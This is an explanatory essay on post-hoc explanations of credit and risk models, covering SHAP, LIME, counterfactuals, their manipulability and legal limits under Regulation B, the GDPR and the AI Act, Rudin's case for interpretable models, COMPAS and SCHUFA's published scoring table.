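The coefficients depend heavily on σ. If all four records count equally, both coefficients are 30 for both lenders. If σ is tiny, both approach 60 for Lender A and zero for Lender B. The zeros are correct in a narrow sense, because changing either fact alone does not change Lender B's score, but a letter telling her that neither her debts nor her arrears mattered would be absurd.

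### SHAP: share out the score

*A Unified Approach to Interpreting Model Predictions* (Lundberg and Lee, 2017) bases SHAP on a method from game theory, which Lloyd Shapley proposed in 1953 for dividing a team's winnings among its players. SHAP treats the facts about the applicant as the players and divides the difference between her score and the average score among them.

Imagine a clerk at Lender A who learns the facts one at a time and estimates the score after each. Before learning anything, he estimates 25, the average of 70, 10, 10 and 10. When he learns that she has high debts, he raises his estimate to 40, because half of the people with high debts score 70 and half score 10. When he learns about the arrears, he raises it to 70. In this order the debts add 15 points and the arrears add 30. In the opposite order the arrears add 15 and the debts add 30. SHAP averages over both orders,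 so each fact gets 22.5 points, and 25 + 22.5 + 22.5 = 70.

At Lender B, the clerk starts from an average of 55. The first fact he hears, whichever it is, raises this to 70, and the second adds nothing. Each fact therefore adds 15 when he hears it first and 0 when he hears it second, an average of 7.5. Adding both averages to the starting point gives 55 + 7.5 + 7.5 = 70.

For a model with n facts, the share of fact i is:

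φᵢ = Σ [ |S|! (n − |S| − 1)! / n! ] × [ v(S ∪ {i}) − v(S) ]

The sum runs over every set S of the other facts. |S| is the number of facts in the set, and v(S) is the clerk's estimate when he knows only those facts. The fraction with the factorials is the proportion of all orders in which exactly the facts in S come before fact i. With two facts, S is either empty or contains the other fact, and each case has a weight of ½.

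The number of subsets doubles with each added input. The twelve criteria in SCHUFA's points table have 4,096 subsets, and 250 inputs have more than any computer could go through. Programs therefore sample the subsets or use the model's structure to shorten the calculation. In *Consistent Individualized Feature Attribution for Tree Ensembles*, Lundberg, Erion and Lee (2018) found a faster exact method for models made of decision trees, which explained a prediction from 1,000 trees with 100 inputs in 0.08 seconds.

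Lundberg and Lee showed that, once v is fixed, only this division meets three conditions: the shares add up to the score, a missing fact gets nothing, and a fact's share never falls when the model changes to make that fact count for more. The even split also seems natural to people. When Lundberg, Erion and Lee showed 34 people a disease model shaped like Lender A's, with fever and cough as the two facts, the most common answer was to give each fact half.

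For a points table whose criteria are treated as independent, SHAP calculates each criterion's share by subtracting the average points for that criterion from the person's points. This is the comparison with all applicants that the commentary on the American Regulation B suggests. In *Explaining Adverse Actions in Credit Decisions Using Shapley Decomposition*, a paper from the bank Wells Fargo, Nair, Feng and colleagues (2022) note that finding the reasons for a refusal is straightforward when a model simply adds up separate contributions, but not when inputs interact. Inputs interact in both of our lenders' models.

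An applicant's shares at Lender B measure how far her score is from the lender's average, not how many points she could win back. Subtracting her 15 points of shares from her score of 70 gives that average, 55, which is above the limit. She might naturally conclude from the 55 that she would still fail after clearing both problems, but she would score 10.

### Counterfactual search: find the nearest acceptance

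A counterfactual explanation leaves the score undivided and looks for a similar record that would have passed. Wachter, Mittelstadt and Russell (2017), in *Counterfactual Explanations without Opening the Black Box*, give the example of someone refused a loan with an income of £30,000 who would have got it with £45,000. They find such records by minimising:

λ (f(x′) − y′)² + d(x, x′)

Here x is the real record, x′ is the altered record, f(x′) is its score and y′ is the target score. The first term penalises missing the target, and d penalises moving far from the real record. The program adjusts the data while holding the model's weights fixed, which is the reverse of training. It raises λ until the score is close enough to the target, repeats the search from several random starting points, and keeps the best result.

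The table is enough to find the counterfactuals for our two lenders. With Lender A, clearing either the debts or the arrears brings the score to 10, so there are two equally near counterfactuals. With Lender B, clearing only one leaves the score at 70, so she has to clear both.

Now suppose each lender sends her a letter based on SHAP. Both letters name high debts and past arrears and give them equal weight. If she has only enough money to pay off her debts, doing so will get her a loan from Lender A but not from Lender B. Including the numbers would not help and might make things worse, because Lender B's smaller shares could suggest that its objections are easier to overcome.

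An extension of SHAP by Lundberg, Erion and Lee does distinguish the lenders, because it separates what each fact contributes by itself from what the two contribute jointly. The debts and the arrears each contribute 15 by themselves with both lenders. The joint effect adds 7.5 to each share with Lender A, where the problems make each other worse, and subtracts 7.5 from each with Lender B, where they overlap. An expert could work out the right advice from whether the joint effect is positive or negative, but most customers would need someone to explain it.

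### What the bank gets to choose

None of these methods has a single correct setting, and the bank or its supplier normally picks one.

SHAP's results depend on the baseline, the case the applicant is compared with. The calculation above used the average of everyone. If a bank instead compares her with someone who has neither problem and scores 10, the shares are 30 and 30 for both lenders, so the numbers no longer differ. If Lender A compares her with an accepted customer who has high debts but no arrears, the arrears get all 60 points and the debts get none.

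This happens in more realistic models too. Sudjianto and Burakov (2026), in *Conditional Weight of Evidence for Gradient-Boosted Credit Models*, simulated an applicant with a recent serious delinquency who was using 53% of her available revolving credit, such as credit cards. When she was compared with a broad group of people who had only just passed, the main reason for the refusal was her delinquency. Although her details and the model stayed the same, the main reason became her use of revolving credit when she was compared with people who had only just passed and had payment histories more like hers.

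Versions of SHAP differ in how they fill in facts treated as unknown, and this can change the reasons given for a decision. Suppose a third lender's model looks only at debts and gives a score of 70 for high debts and 10 otherwise. Half of the lender's customers have high debts, and the same customers have arrears. For a customer with both, one version of SHAP infers the debts from the arrears and gives each fact 15 points, although the model never uses arrears. Another version fills in the unknown debts at random from all customers, and gives debts 30 points and arrears none. Regulation B requires reasons that the lender actually considered or scored, so naming arrears would be wrong. The commonly used Python package for SHAP takes the random approach, which avoids this error but may test the model on combinations of facts that no real customer has.

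When an explanation tells a rejected loan applicant the smallest change that would have got her approved, the answer depends on how the lender compares different kinds of change. *The Hidden Assumptions Behind Counterfactual Explanations and Principal Reasons* (Barocas, Selbst and Raghavan, 2019) describes a hypothetical lender whose data make $5,000 of income equivalent to a year of work, and a competitor whose data make it $10,000. Suppose an applicant would be approved with either $6,000 more income or one more year in her job. The first lender would tell her she needed the extra year, and the second would tell her she needed the extra income, even if both used the same model. Neither scale takes into account which change would be easier for her.

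Wachter and colleagues tested this on a small neural network that predicted law students' first-year grades from their earlier grades, entrance exam score and race. For a Black student with a grade average of 3.3 and an exam score of 28, they searched for the closest record with an average prediction. When they counted a grade point and an exam point as equal changes, the search produced a grade average of 5.3, although American averages normally stop at about 4. When they scaled each input by how much it typically varies, the grade average stayed at 3.3 and the exam score rose to 33.5. Both results also changed the student's race to white.

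**What counts as changeable.** People can't change their race, so a counterfactual search meant to give useful advice would exclude it. But the student would then never learn that race had counted against them. Barocas and colleagues warn that counterfactuals limited to easy changes can hide exactly the facts that matter most in a discrimination case. A bank might therefore exclude race either to give helpful advice or to conceal discrimination. Even when a search allows race to change, a counterfactual that leaves it unchanged does not prove that race was irrelevant.

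Arrears pose a different problem because the applicant cannot undo a late payment and can only wait until it drops off her record. If the lenders treat arrears as fixed, Lender A should tell her to pay off her debts, but Lender B has no advice to give because nothing she can do now would be enough.

Cheon, Friedler and Ustun (2024), in *Feature Responsiveness Scores*, use the phrase "reasons without recourse" for letters that list facts that cannot reverse the refusal. In one of their credit examples, all four of the top SHAP factors were either impossible to change, like age, or useless to change alone. Two other inputs, monthly income and the number of credit lines, would have worked. They propose scoring each fact by the share of possible changes to it that would reverse the decision. If both problems are changeable, each scores 1 with Lender A and 0 with Lender B. The zeros are a useful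 warning, but she can't tell from them whether she must change several things at once or has no way to pass.

The bank also chooses which interest rate the explanation targets. It can tell the applicant what would get her a loan at a high rate and leave out what would get her a lower one. Barocas and colleagues point out that the bank could choose the rate that earns it the most.

Counterfactual advice can also be out of date by the time someone has followed it. *We Need Explanation Cards to Connect Explanation Algorithms to the Real World* (Günther, Szabados and colleagues, 2026) describes a 32-year-old whose bank tells her to raise her account balance from $4,000 to $14,000. If she saves $5,000 a year, she will be 34 when she reapplies, and the bank has not told her whether the same balance would be enough at that age. The paper suggests adding the conditions under which the advice holds.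 In its example from German credit data, saving at least 100 marks works only if the applicant does not also open a checking account. Such additions matter because, as *When Are Local Post-hoc Explanations Informative?* (Günther, Szabados and colleagues, 2026) proves, neither SHAP values nor nearest counterfactuals reveal how a model treats other records unless one already knows that the model is fairly simple.

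### Which output fits which legal phrase?

| Legal wording | Output that could serve | What the bank would have to add |
|---|---|---|
| Principal reasons for a refusal (Regulation B) | SHAP shares, with all applicants or those who only just passed as the baseline | A specific name for each reason |
| Main elements of the decision (Article 86 of the AI Act) | SHAP shares or LIME coefficients, possibly with a counterfactual | The system's role, and what any human contributed |
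| How far a change in the data would have led to a different result (*Dun & Bradstreet*) | A counterfactual | Which other changes would undo it |

According to Cheon and colleagues, many companies already use SHAP or LIME to choose the factors they list for consumers. The output still needs editing. For example, Sudjianto and Burakov group balance, credit limit and utilisation because these depend on each other, but a large attribution to the group does not show whether the notice should name a high balance or a low limit.

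Sovrano and colleagues rank SHAP first among ten methods for Article 86, with a score of 0.8 out of 1. The score is based on their own judgement of each method, not on measurements. They give SHAP full marks for naming only inputs that influence the result, but the version of SHAP that attributes the result to arrears, which the model does not use, would not deserve full marks.

A counterfactual is a poor substitute for principal reasons, because the easiest thing to change may have played little part in the refusal. Barocas and colleagues observe that principal reasons serve more to justify the decision and counterfactuals more to give advice.

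Lender B would do best to skip all three methods and state the rule it applied: "We refuse anyone who has high debts or past arrears." The applicant can work out the rest from that. A bank whose model is too complex to state in one sentence could at least combine the outputs of two methods and write, "Your debts and your arrears counted equally against you. Clearing only one of them would not have changed our decision."

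## Can these explanations be relied on in a dispute?

A bank has little reason to write such a candid letter if it expects the applicant to use it in court. Bordt, Finck and colleagues call this an *adversarial* setting in *Post-Hoc Explanations Fail to Achieve their Purpose in Adversarial Contexts* (2022). In a cooperative setting, such as a team of engineers using SHAP to debug a model, everyone wants to find the fault, whereas a bank that has refused a loan wants the refusal to stand. The bank also chooses the model, the explanation method and its settings, and the people the method compares the applicant with.

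If several accurate explanations of a refusal exist, the bank can send the one that is hardest to challenge. It has reason not to send a false one, because *Dun & Bradstreet* requires it to explain the procedure it actually applied, and a false explanation could lose it a lawsuit. Bordt and colleagues add that people learn whom to trust over many dealings, whereas a refused applicant usually gets a single letter that she cannot test.

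### More than a hundred accurate answers

Bordt and colleagues tested how much choice a bank has in explaining a decision, in several experiments on small public datasets. One dataset, German Credit, describes 1,000 borrowers by 20 facts each. With a common type of black-box model, they found more than 100 different counterfactuals for each person. All were accurate, so a bank could tell an applicant that more time in the job would have reversed the decision, and not mention that a different age would have reversed it too.

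They also applied four attribution methods to one person's result from an income model with 12 inputs. SHAP attributed a large share of the result to the first input, while a method based on counterfactuals attributed the largest share to the ninth. The methods measure different things, so none of them had made a mistake. Satyapriya Krishna and colleagues named this the disagreement problem in a 2022 study, which found that data scientists often resolved such conflicts with improvised rules of thumb. In a dispute, a bank's lawyers could choose whichever explanation best suited the bank's case.

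Even if the law fixed the explanation method, the bank could still choose the model. On a diabetes dataset, Bordt and colleagues trained a linear regression and a random forest (a model that combines many decision trees). The two models agreed on 94% of predictions, yet SHAP explained them differently even for a patient on whom they agreed. On the German data, for a typical borrower, fewer than half of the counterfactuals that worked for one model also worked for another. SHAP and the counterfactual search may have described each model correctly, but a bank could train several equally accurate models and keep the one with the most presentable explanations. Günther and colleagues cite work from 2024 on developing models whose explanations always look harmless.

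Judges should also be wary of charts that merely look plausible. Bordt and colleagues trained a classifier on breast cancer data until it was 96% accurate, then trained the same kind of classifier on random labels. The SHAP charts for the two were hard to tell apart. These examples are illustrations, mostly for individual records, so they don't show how often a real lender has this much freedom.

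### Models built to fool the method

Dylan Slack and colleagues went further in 2020 and built models designed to make LIME and SHAP give misleading explanations. Both methods test a model on altered records, many of which could not belong to a real person, and the researchers exploited this. Suppose everyone in a certain district has the local dialling code. A method that changes one fact at a time will create records of people who live in the district but have a code from elsewhere. A dishonest lender can add a rule that detects these mismatched records and scores them by income, while scoring real customers by district. The explanation will then overstate the influence of income and understate that of the district. The researchers' models used race or sex to decide on real records, but LIME and SHAP often listed irrelevant inputs as the main reason.

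An expert who reads the lender's code might find such a rule. Bordt and colleagues think it is much harder to object to a choice of model or settings, since more than one choice is often reasonable. Hyunseung Hwang and colleagues showed in 2025 that SHAP's results also depend on another innocent-looking choice, how the provider encodes the data, for instance whether it records age in years or in bands.

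Explanations can mislead unintentionally. Leonelli (2026), in *Beyond Post-hoc Explanation*, cites a 2018 finding that slightly different inputs can get very different explanations even when the prediction stays the same. He concludes that post-hoc explanations cannot support a genuine challenge, because the person would be disputing an approximation rather than the model. This conclusion is too strong for counterfactual explanations, which anyone with access to the model can confirm by running the altered record through it.

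But the explanations are still unstable. In their 2026 paper on explanation cards, Günther and colleagues trained a random forest of 100 trees on heart disease data and computed SHAP values for one patient and the 50 most similar patients. Age raised the predicted risk for some patients and lowered it for others of nearly the same age. Each value could be correct for its patient, but a court that saw only one of them would get a poor idea of how the model treats age.

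### What can an explanation rule out?

Günther and colleagues argue in *When Are Local Post-hoc Explanations Informative?* that inventing a better method would not be enough, because the difficulty lies in explaining a complex model one case at a time. They start from what the recipient can work out from an explanation.

Suppose an applicant with record x₀ knows only that the bank's model f belongs to some family F, such as all decision trees. Her score lets her rule out every model that would have given her a different one. The explanation lets her also rule out the models for which it would be wrong:

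F_predict = all models g in F with g(x₀) = f(x₀)

F_explain = all models in F_predict for which the same explanation is valid at x₀

Now draw a random sample S of other people. The explanation is *informative* if there is a positive probability that the models in F_predict could produce some pattern of scores for S that no model in F_explain could produce:

P(F_explain on S ⊊ F_predict on S) > 0

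This standard is easy to meet, because an explanation only has to rule out one pattern. If an explanation doesn't meet it, the applicant learns nothing certain about the scores of any such sample beyond what she already knew from her own score.

Suppose the score depends only on debts. She owes 30,000 euros and scores 70, and the bank explains that at her level of debt the score rises by 2 points per thousand euros. If the model is a straight line, she can work out the score for any other debt. Someone who owes 10,000 euros, for example, scores 30. But suppose the model may stray from a straight line by up to a hundredth of a point. Nobody would notice a ripple that small in the scores, but it can be as steep as the modeller likes. The score could therefore rise at the stated rate at exactly 30,000 euros even if scores generally fall as debt increases. The explanation would still be true,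 but she could not use it to tell whether scores generally rise or fall with debt, or how quickly.

The same thing happens with SHAP and decision trees. A decision tree sorts people through a chain of yes-or-no questions, and its depth is the most questions anyone has to answer. Apart from the model's overall average, the applicant's SHAP values depend only on records that share at least one exact value with hers. If she owes 30,412 euros, a tree of unlimited depth can give any result to someone who owes 30,413 and differs from her in everything else, without changing her explanation.

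Günther and colleagues prove similar results for several methods. One is the *anchor*, a rule such as "applicants with arrears and debts over 20,000 euros are refused", reported with the share of cases in which it holds.

| Explanation | Uninformative for | Informative for |
|---|---|---|
| SHAP values | Decision trees of any depth | Trees with a known limit on depth |
| Counterfactual without a guarantee that it is the nearest | Decision trees of any depth, and continuous models in general | Trees with a known limit on depth |
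| Counterfactual guaranteed to be the nearest | – | All of these models |
| Anchor with exceptions | Decision trees of any depth | Trees with a known limit on depth |
| Anchor without exceptions | – | Decision trees of any depth |

A guaranteed nearest counterfactual is much stronger than an ordinary one because it implies that every record closer to the applicant's would also have led to a refusal. An ordinary counterfactual describes only one record. The programs people use in practice search by trial and error and cannot give this guarantee.

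A known limit on depth helps because a tree of depth K has at most 2^K end points, so it cannot give arbitrary scores to more than 2^K people. The proof for SHAP relies on groups larger than this. At a depth of 3, a group of nine people, including the applicant, is enough. At a depth of 30, the proof needs more than a billion people. The guarantee is therefore useful to a claimant only if the tree is quite shallow.

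Gathering more letters does not solve the problem either. For the complex families in the table, explanations from any finite number of people remain uninformative (for anchors, as long as the rules do not overlap). A consumer organisation that pooled 500 SHAP explanations from one bank could not be certain from them how the model would treat the next customer.

Blair Bilodeau and colleagues proved a related result about feature attribution in 2024. For fairly rich families of models, methods such as SHAP can do no better than guessing at how the model behaves, for instance whether raising an input would raise the score. In the heart disease data, for example, the SHAP values for age rose with age across one patient and the 50 most similar ones. But when Günther and colleagues raised only that patient's age, the predicted risk fell.

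An outsider would also struggle to catch a bank that made up its explanations. Robi Bhattacharjee and Ulrike von Luxburg (2024) studied an auditor who collects many people's decisions and explanations and looks for contradictions. They proved that the auditor may need an enormous number of cases, especially when a model has many inputs and each explanation applies only to very similar people. With 40 yes-or-no facts, there are more than a trillion possible records. If people were spread evenly across them, a sample of 10,000 people would probably not include any two who differed in fewer than three facts. Real customers are more alike than that, which helps the auditor, but real models also use inputs with many more than two possible values.

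### What do the theorems leave open?

None of this shows that any particular explanation is false. The informativeness theorems cover tabular data, mostly with inputs that can take any value on a scale. Günther and colleagues prove that SHAP is informative for models that only distinguish a fixed grid of cases, as long as every combination of inputs can occur. Lenders A and B used models of this kind, with high debts and arrears as the only inputs.

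The theorems also require certainty. An explanation fails if the applicant's conclusion from it would be false for even one model in the family, however contrived. Civil courts usually decide on what is probable, and a SHAP chart might well make it more probable that debts mattered. Günther and colleagues leave such arguments to future research. To make one in a lawsuit, though, the claimant would have to assume that the bank did not choose its model for the explanations it would produce, and claimants often doubt the other side's good faith.

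Even when an honest bank computes SHAP values perfectly and presents them clearly, they are uninformative if its model may be arbitrarily complex and the bank tells the customer nothing else about the model.

### An error nearby

An accurate explanation can make a model look absurd without showing that it was wrong to refuse the applicant. *Explainable AI Isn't Enough! Rethinking Algorithmic Contestability* (Freiesleben, Meding and König, 2026) gives an example from the German data, in which a decision tree refused a request for 1,344 marks but would have approved one for 1,382. People expect nearly identical requests to get the same answer, and they do not expect a larger request to succeed where a smaller one failed, so one of the two results seems wrong. The bank can reply that the mistake was the approval at 1,382.

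A counterfactual explanation can expose a fault in a model even when the decision it explains was correct. Freiesleben and colleagues construct a case in which a bank means to approve everyone whose true chance of repaying, on a scale from 0 to 1, is at least 0.5. Its faulty model approves only those between 0.25 and 0.75, so it refuses a person at 0.2 but would approve someone at 0.26. That counterfactual exposes the fault, but the bank should have refused both people.

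The researchers prove the same limit for LIME and anchors. When such an explanation conflicts with a sound rule of thumb, it can show that the model makes mistakes on some cases close to the applicant's, but most models make some mistakes. The 38-mark case is extreme because the researchers picked the refused applicant with the closest counterfactual and let the tree grow until it fitted its training data too closely. The tree was right 68% of the time, while approving everyone would have been right about 70% of the time. A better model would produce fewer absurd results, but the bank could still answer each of them in the same way.

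Freiesleben and colleagues recommend three other kinds of evidence that are not explanations in the usual technical sense. The simplest is a wrong fact in the applicant's file, combined with *what-if access*, which lets her run the model with the correct fact and see whether the decision changes. Another is something the model never considered, such as the handwritten drafts of a student accused of cheating.

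The remaining kind is disagreement between equally good models. Suppose the bank trains its model 100 times, changing only arbitrary settings such as the random starting point, and 60 versions refuse her while 40 accept her. Either 60 or 40 of the versions are wrong, depending on whether her data warrant a loan, so a version picked at random had at least a 40% chance of getting her case wrong. The bank's refusal may still have been correct, but its procedure is unreliable for her, and the bank would find it hard to explain why she should bear the result of an arbitrary setting.

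Freiesleben and colleagues write that the GDPR arguably already gives people rights to all this evidence, as it entitles them to give their view and a recital tells controllers to minimise errors. Courts may not read the regulation that broadly. A German claimant who asked how many alternative models would have accepted her could expect to be told that her question concerns the model's scientific robustness, which the Federal Court of Justice has held to be outside Article 15.

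A discrimination claim is different because the applicant does not have to show that she would have repaid the loan. A counterfactual that changes only her sex could support her case. Freiesleben and colleagues deliberately leave such ethical objections aside. In practice, a bank that can choose from more than a hundred counterfactuals is unlikely to send her the one that changes only her sex. If an official made the final decision, she also needs to understand how the official used the model's recommendation, as *Counterfactual Explanations and the Scope of Contestability* (2026) points out.

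### A card for the savings account

The advice to save at least 100 marks and not open a checking account comes from an *explanation card*, the format that Günther and colleagues propose for stating when an explanation holds. A decision tree trained on the German data had refused an applicant with no savings. The rest of the card sets out how far the advice holds:

- Housing and other loans make no difference.
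- A change in other facts, such as the applicant's job or number of dependants, may lead to another refusal.
- Similar applicants under 26.5 years old, with no checking account and less than 100 marks saved, get the same refusal and the same advice.

To work out these conditions, the researchers first had a program search for a counterfactual. They then followed the altered record through the tree and wrote down the result of each test on the way to approval, such as whether savings exceed a certain amount. These results define a range of records that all get a loan. For the statement about similar applicants, they shifted this range back by the recommended change, here 100 marks of savings, and kept the part that overlaps with the range of refused records. Everyone in the overlap is refused now but would be approved after making the same change.

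The card describes a region instead of a single point, and Günther and colleagues prove that this makes the explanation informative. It also makes it easier to show that the bank gave a wrong explanation. If an applicant follows the card's advice, changes nothing else and is refused again by the same model, the card was wrong. An ordinary SHAP chart can't be tested this way. The card also shows that opening a checking account would count against the applicant, which the bank may have to justify.

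However, a 26-year-old who reapplies a year later is too old for the group described on the card, so the advice is not guaranteed to still work. The bank also writes the card itself, so somebody has to check it. Both published examples for counterfactuals use single decision trees, where the boxes are easy to find. Finding them in a large neural network would be much harder.

Günther and colleagues also designed a card for SHAP, aimed at doctors, which plots the SHAP values for similar patients and shows how much the prediction actually changes when one input changes. For a random forest of unlimited depth, the plot showed that the SHAP values did not reflect the model's behaviour at all. A doctor would find that useful, but a bank in a dispute would be unlikely to disclose it voluntarily. Günther and colleagues leave user testing to future work.

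### Scoring the methods against the AI Act

A regulator could instead try to restrict banks to methods that suit the law, perhaps using the ranking by Sovrano and colleagues that put SHAP first for Article 86. That ranking, however, is based on ratings from 1 to 5 for properties such as faithfulness and stability, weighted by what the researchers think each article requires. ChatGPT drafted the ratings, and the researchers changed every one after reviewing the literature.

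In a dispute, the important property is *adversarial robustness*, or how hard an explanation is to manipulate. SHAP gets 4 for this and LIME gets 1, although Slack and colleagues fooled both. Sovrano and colleagues treat it as only partly required for Article 86 and give it half weight. SHAP's total of 0.80 is the average of 0.8 for robustness, 1.0 for faithfulness and 0.6 for brevity. If SHAP's adversarial robustness rating were 1, like LIME's, its robustness score would fall to 0.6 and its total to 0.73. SHAP would still rank first, ahead of anchors at 0.68.

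A method can therefore rank first even if an opponent can easily manipulate it. The ranking may help an engineer who wants to explain a model honestly, but a judge should not take it as a reason to trust a particular SHAP chart. The paper warns that its scores are not proof of compliance.

### Testing the model instead

Bordt and colleagues suggest giving an independent examiner access to the model. The examiner must be able to submit records and see the results to check whether an explanation fits the model. But they argue that an examiner with that access can ignore the explanation and look for the problem directly.

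Suppose a court appoints an expert to find out whether a bank's model discriminates against women. The expert chooses the method and its settings without the bank's input. The expert takes 1,000 refused applications from women, changes only the recorded sex, and runs them through the model again. If the model now approves 80, sex affected those 80 decisions, and the court can see whether the claimant's is among them. If it approves none, the expert still has to look for proxies, such as a type of job that mostly women do.

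The expert also has to watch for tricks like the one with the dialling codes, since a model that recognises artificial records could behave well during the test. She can change related facts together, compare real applicants who are alike in everything else, or ask for the source code and training data. Bordt and colleagues consider full access to the code and data powerful in principle, but they caution that researchers still need to establish which legal questions such tests can answer, and that examiners may lack the resources to run them.

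*Dun & Bradstreet* provides part of the legal basis, since a company can no longer keep disputed information from the court by pleading a trade secret. But the ruling did not settle whether an expert may run the model, which will often depend on national rules of evidence.

Before testing the model, the expert should check that it is the version the bank used for the disputed decision, because lenders update their models and a newer version may no longer contain the fault. She can rerun old applications and compare the results with the scores the bank recorded at the time, much as the Vienna expert wanted to do with other people's scores. This work costs far more than CK's ten-euro phone contract was worth, so authorities and consumer organisations are more likely to pay for it than a single refused customer is.

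## Should consequential decisions be made only by models that people can read?

If everyone in the courtroom could follow a bank's model, the court would hardly need an expert to check the bank's explanation of it. Rudin (2018) argues in *Stop Explaining Black Box Machine Learning Models for High Stakes Decisions* that courts, lenders and hospitals should use such models from the start.

Suppose a bank uses a simple model to explain a black box's decisions about loan applicants. If the simple model always matched the black box, the bank wouldn't need the black box. If the two agree only 90% of the time, an applicant can't tell whether the explanation is wrong in her case, and Rudin thinks this is enough to undermine trust in both the explanations and the black box.

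This argument works well against approximations like LIME's, but less well against counterfactual explanations, which can be entirely true of a model that nobody can read. Rudin objects to counterfactuals because they don't help a decision-maker combine the model's output with facts outside the model's input.

Rudin's main example is COMPAS, a commercial score that American courts use to predict whether a defendant will be arrested again. It was the subject of the Wisconsin sentencing case *Loomis*. COMPAS doesn't factor in how serious the current crime is, so the judge has to consider that separately. Rudin suspects that many judges don't know this, though they would if they could read the model.

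Long questionnaires are also more likely to contain mistakes. COMPAS needs more than 130 facts about each defendant. If clerks get 1% of the entries wrong, about 73% of forms with 130 entries will contain at least one error, compared with about 3% of forms with three entries.

A stand-in has already caused confusion about COMPAS. In 2016 the news organisation ProPublica accused COMPAS of racial bias, partly because a linear model that imitated its scores relied on race. Rudin replies that COMPAS may not use race at all, except through race's correlation with age and criminal history. ProPublica also found, without relying on the stand-in, that COMPAS wrongly rated Black defendants as high-risk more often than white defendants.

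### Three rules instead of 130 questions

Rudin's alternative is a short list of rules, which a program called CORELS derived from the records of defendants in Broward County, Florida:

1. If the person is male and aged 18 to 20, predict an arrest within two years.
2. Otherwise, if the person is aged 21 to 23 and has two or three prior offences, predict an arrest.
3. Otherwise, if the person has more than three prior offences, predict an arrest.
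4. Otherwise, predict no arrest.

For a 22-year-old woman with two prior offences, the first rule does not apply but the second does, so the model predicts an arrest. Her lawyer can see that the prediction would change if one of the offences were someone else's, or if she were 24. The lawyer can also tell the judge that the model does not use any information about her new job.

CORELS looks for the list that minimises:

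share of wrong predictions + λ × number of rules

With λ = 0.01, CORELS adds a rule only if it reduces the error rate by at least one percentage point. Trying every possible list of rules would take far too long, so CORELS uses theorems to exclude most of them without testing them. It found the best list for the Florida data in under a minute.

### The price in accuracy

Rudin reports that COMPAS and the rule list make similar errors on the Florida data, although many engineers believe that a readable model has to be less accurate. Julia Dressel and Hany Farid found in 2018 that a formula using only age and the number of previous convictions was right about 67% of the time, compared with 65% for COMPAS. Untrained people recruited online did about as well as COMPAS when the researchers pooled their answers.

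These results reflect badly on COMPAS, a commercial product, but they are a weak test of Rudin's general claim. Experts designed COMPAS by hand, and Rudin thinks it would be readable if its owner published it. So the results compare simple models with a secret one, which may not be as good as the best that machine learning can produce.

A 2018 credit-scoring contest provides better evidence. FICO asked entrants to build a black box that predicts defaults and then explain it. Rudin's team submitted a readable model instead and won a prize. She reports that readable models performed as well as black boxes on FICO's data.

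Rudin explains such results with the *Rashomon set*, which is all the models whose accuracy is within a chosen margin of the best. If the data are limited, this set may be large and varied, in which case it probably contains a simple model. That is a reason to look for a simple model, though one may not exist.

Newer comparisons on tabular data have mixed results. In 2025 Sven Kruschel and colleagues tested seven kinds of additive model against seven commonly used machine learning models on 20 datasets. An additive model draws a separate curve for each input and adds up the results, so it works like a points table with finer steps. They found no strict trade-off between accuracy and readability. But in the same year Noah Hollmann and colleagues presented TabPFN, a neural network trained in advance on artificial tables. Although people can't read it like a points table, it clearly beat earlier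 methods on datasets of up to 10,000 rows.

Even a small difference in accuracy can matter. If a black box is right about one more applicant in a hundred than a readable model, a lender with 100,000 applications makes 1,000 fewer mistakes by using it, and some of those mistakes would have been refusing people who would have repaid. Rudin responds that readable models help people find faults in the data. When she worked on predicting failures in New York's electrical grid, the choice of algorithm changed performance by at most 1%, while interpreting the results and reprocessing the data improved it significantly.

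She proposes banning black boxes from certain high-stakes decisions whenever a readable model performs equally well. Her weaker proposal would require organisations that introduce a black box to report how accurate readable models are on the same task. The weaker version is easier to apply because nobody has to define "equally well". But a company selling a black box has little reason to try hard to build a good rival to it, so someone else should run the comparison.

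### SCHUFA publishes its points

SCHUFA's new score, which BBVA's *The new SCHUFA score* dates to 17 March 2026, is a large-scale test of this approach. SCHUFA calls it "the world's first completely transparent score for creditworthiness checks". Four of its twelve criteria work as follows:

| Criterion | No points | Most points |
|---|---|---|
| Enquiries and new contracts for current accounts and credit cards in the past year | Three or more | 117 for none |
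| Enquiries from outside banking in the past year | Four or more | 99 for none or one |
| Age of oldest credit card | Under six months | 81 from 15 years |
| Age of oldest bank contract | Under three months | 69 from 20 years |

Suppose a woman has 740 points, an old current account with an overdraft, no credit card and no recent enquiries. She wants a credit card, and also a loan from a bank that refuses everyone under 700. According to SCHUFA, its score gives her 24 points for having no card and would give her none for a brand-new one. The bank's enquiry about the card would also reduce her points for enquiries from 117 to 82. Getting the card would therefore lower her score to 681, too low for the loan.

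After six months the card earns 14 points, which brings her to 695. After a year it earns 23 and the enquiry no longer counts, so she is back to 739 if nothing else has changed. She can work this out before applying for anything, and take out the loan first. Under the German judgments on the old score, she could have demanded an explanation only after being refused.

She can also check whether SCHUFA has recorded the right facts and added up the points correctly, but not whether people with new credit cards default more often. SCHUFA holds the data needed to test that, and the data are themselves controversial. banking.vision describes media reports from July 2026 that SCHUFA keeps old records beyond the official retention periods. SCHUFA says that business customers use the old records to test what its current score would have been in the past.

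SCHUFA calculates no score for minors, people with unsettled payment problems, or anyone without a bank contract whom it has known for less than six months. These people have no points to check, so a recent immigrant may get no help from the published table.

### The scores beside the score

In September 2026, the broadcaster NDR and the newspaper Süddeutsche Zeitung reported that banks can also buy a separate SCHUFA score for mortgages (summarised in Hesse, 2026, *Neuer Schufa-Score*). SCHUFA has offered the mortgage score since summer 2025, and banks request it about 300 times a week. Some large customers can get extra data from a pool of 40 criteria, such as the number of existing loans. vzbv and the campaign group AlgorithmWatch object that consumers can't follow these assessments in the same way.

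SCHUFA replies that it never promised to offer only one score. Its new score is meant to replace six older industry scores by the end of 2028, so a company that refuses someone today may still be using an older one.

IT Finanzmagazin's *Transparenzoffensive in Gefahr* (2026), a comment in the financial trade press, defends special models. A bank would be making a mistake if it assessed a 500,000-euro mortgage in the same way as a 5,000-euro consumer loan. This is a reason to use a different model but not to keep it secret, because SCHUFA could publish a second points table for mortgages. If Germany's new scoring law covers the mortgage score, borrowers can at least ask what influences it most.

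Banks also combine SCHUFA's score with their own data and rules, so a customer can understand every point in her score and still not know why the bank refused her.

### Images and free text

Points tables suit data that fits into rows and columns. A photograph consists of millions of pixels, and a rule about any single pixel would be useless. Rudin describes neural networks that compare parts of a picture with parts of training pictures. To identify a sparrow, such a network finds that the head and throat resemble those of known sparrows and adds up the weighted similarities. These networks were about as accurate as the black boxes from which the researchers derived them. A person can see which parts the network matched, but the measure of similarity it has learned remains hard to read.

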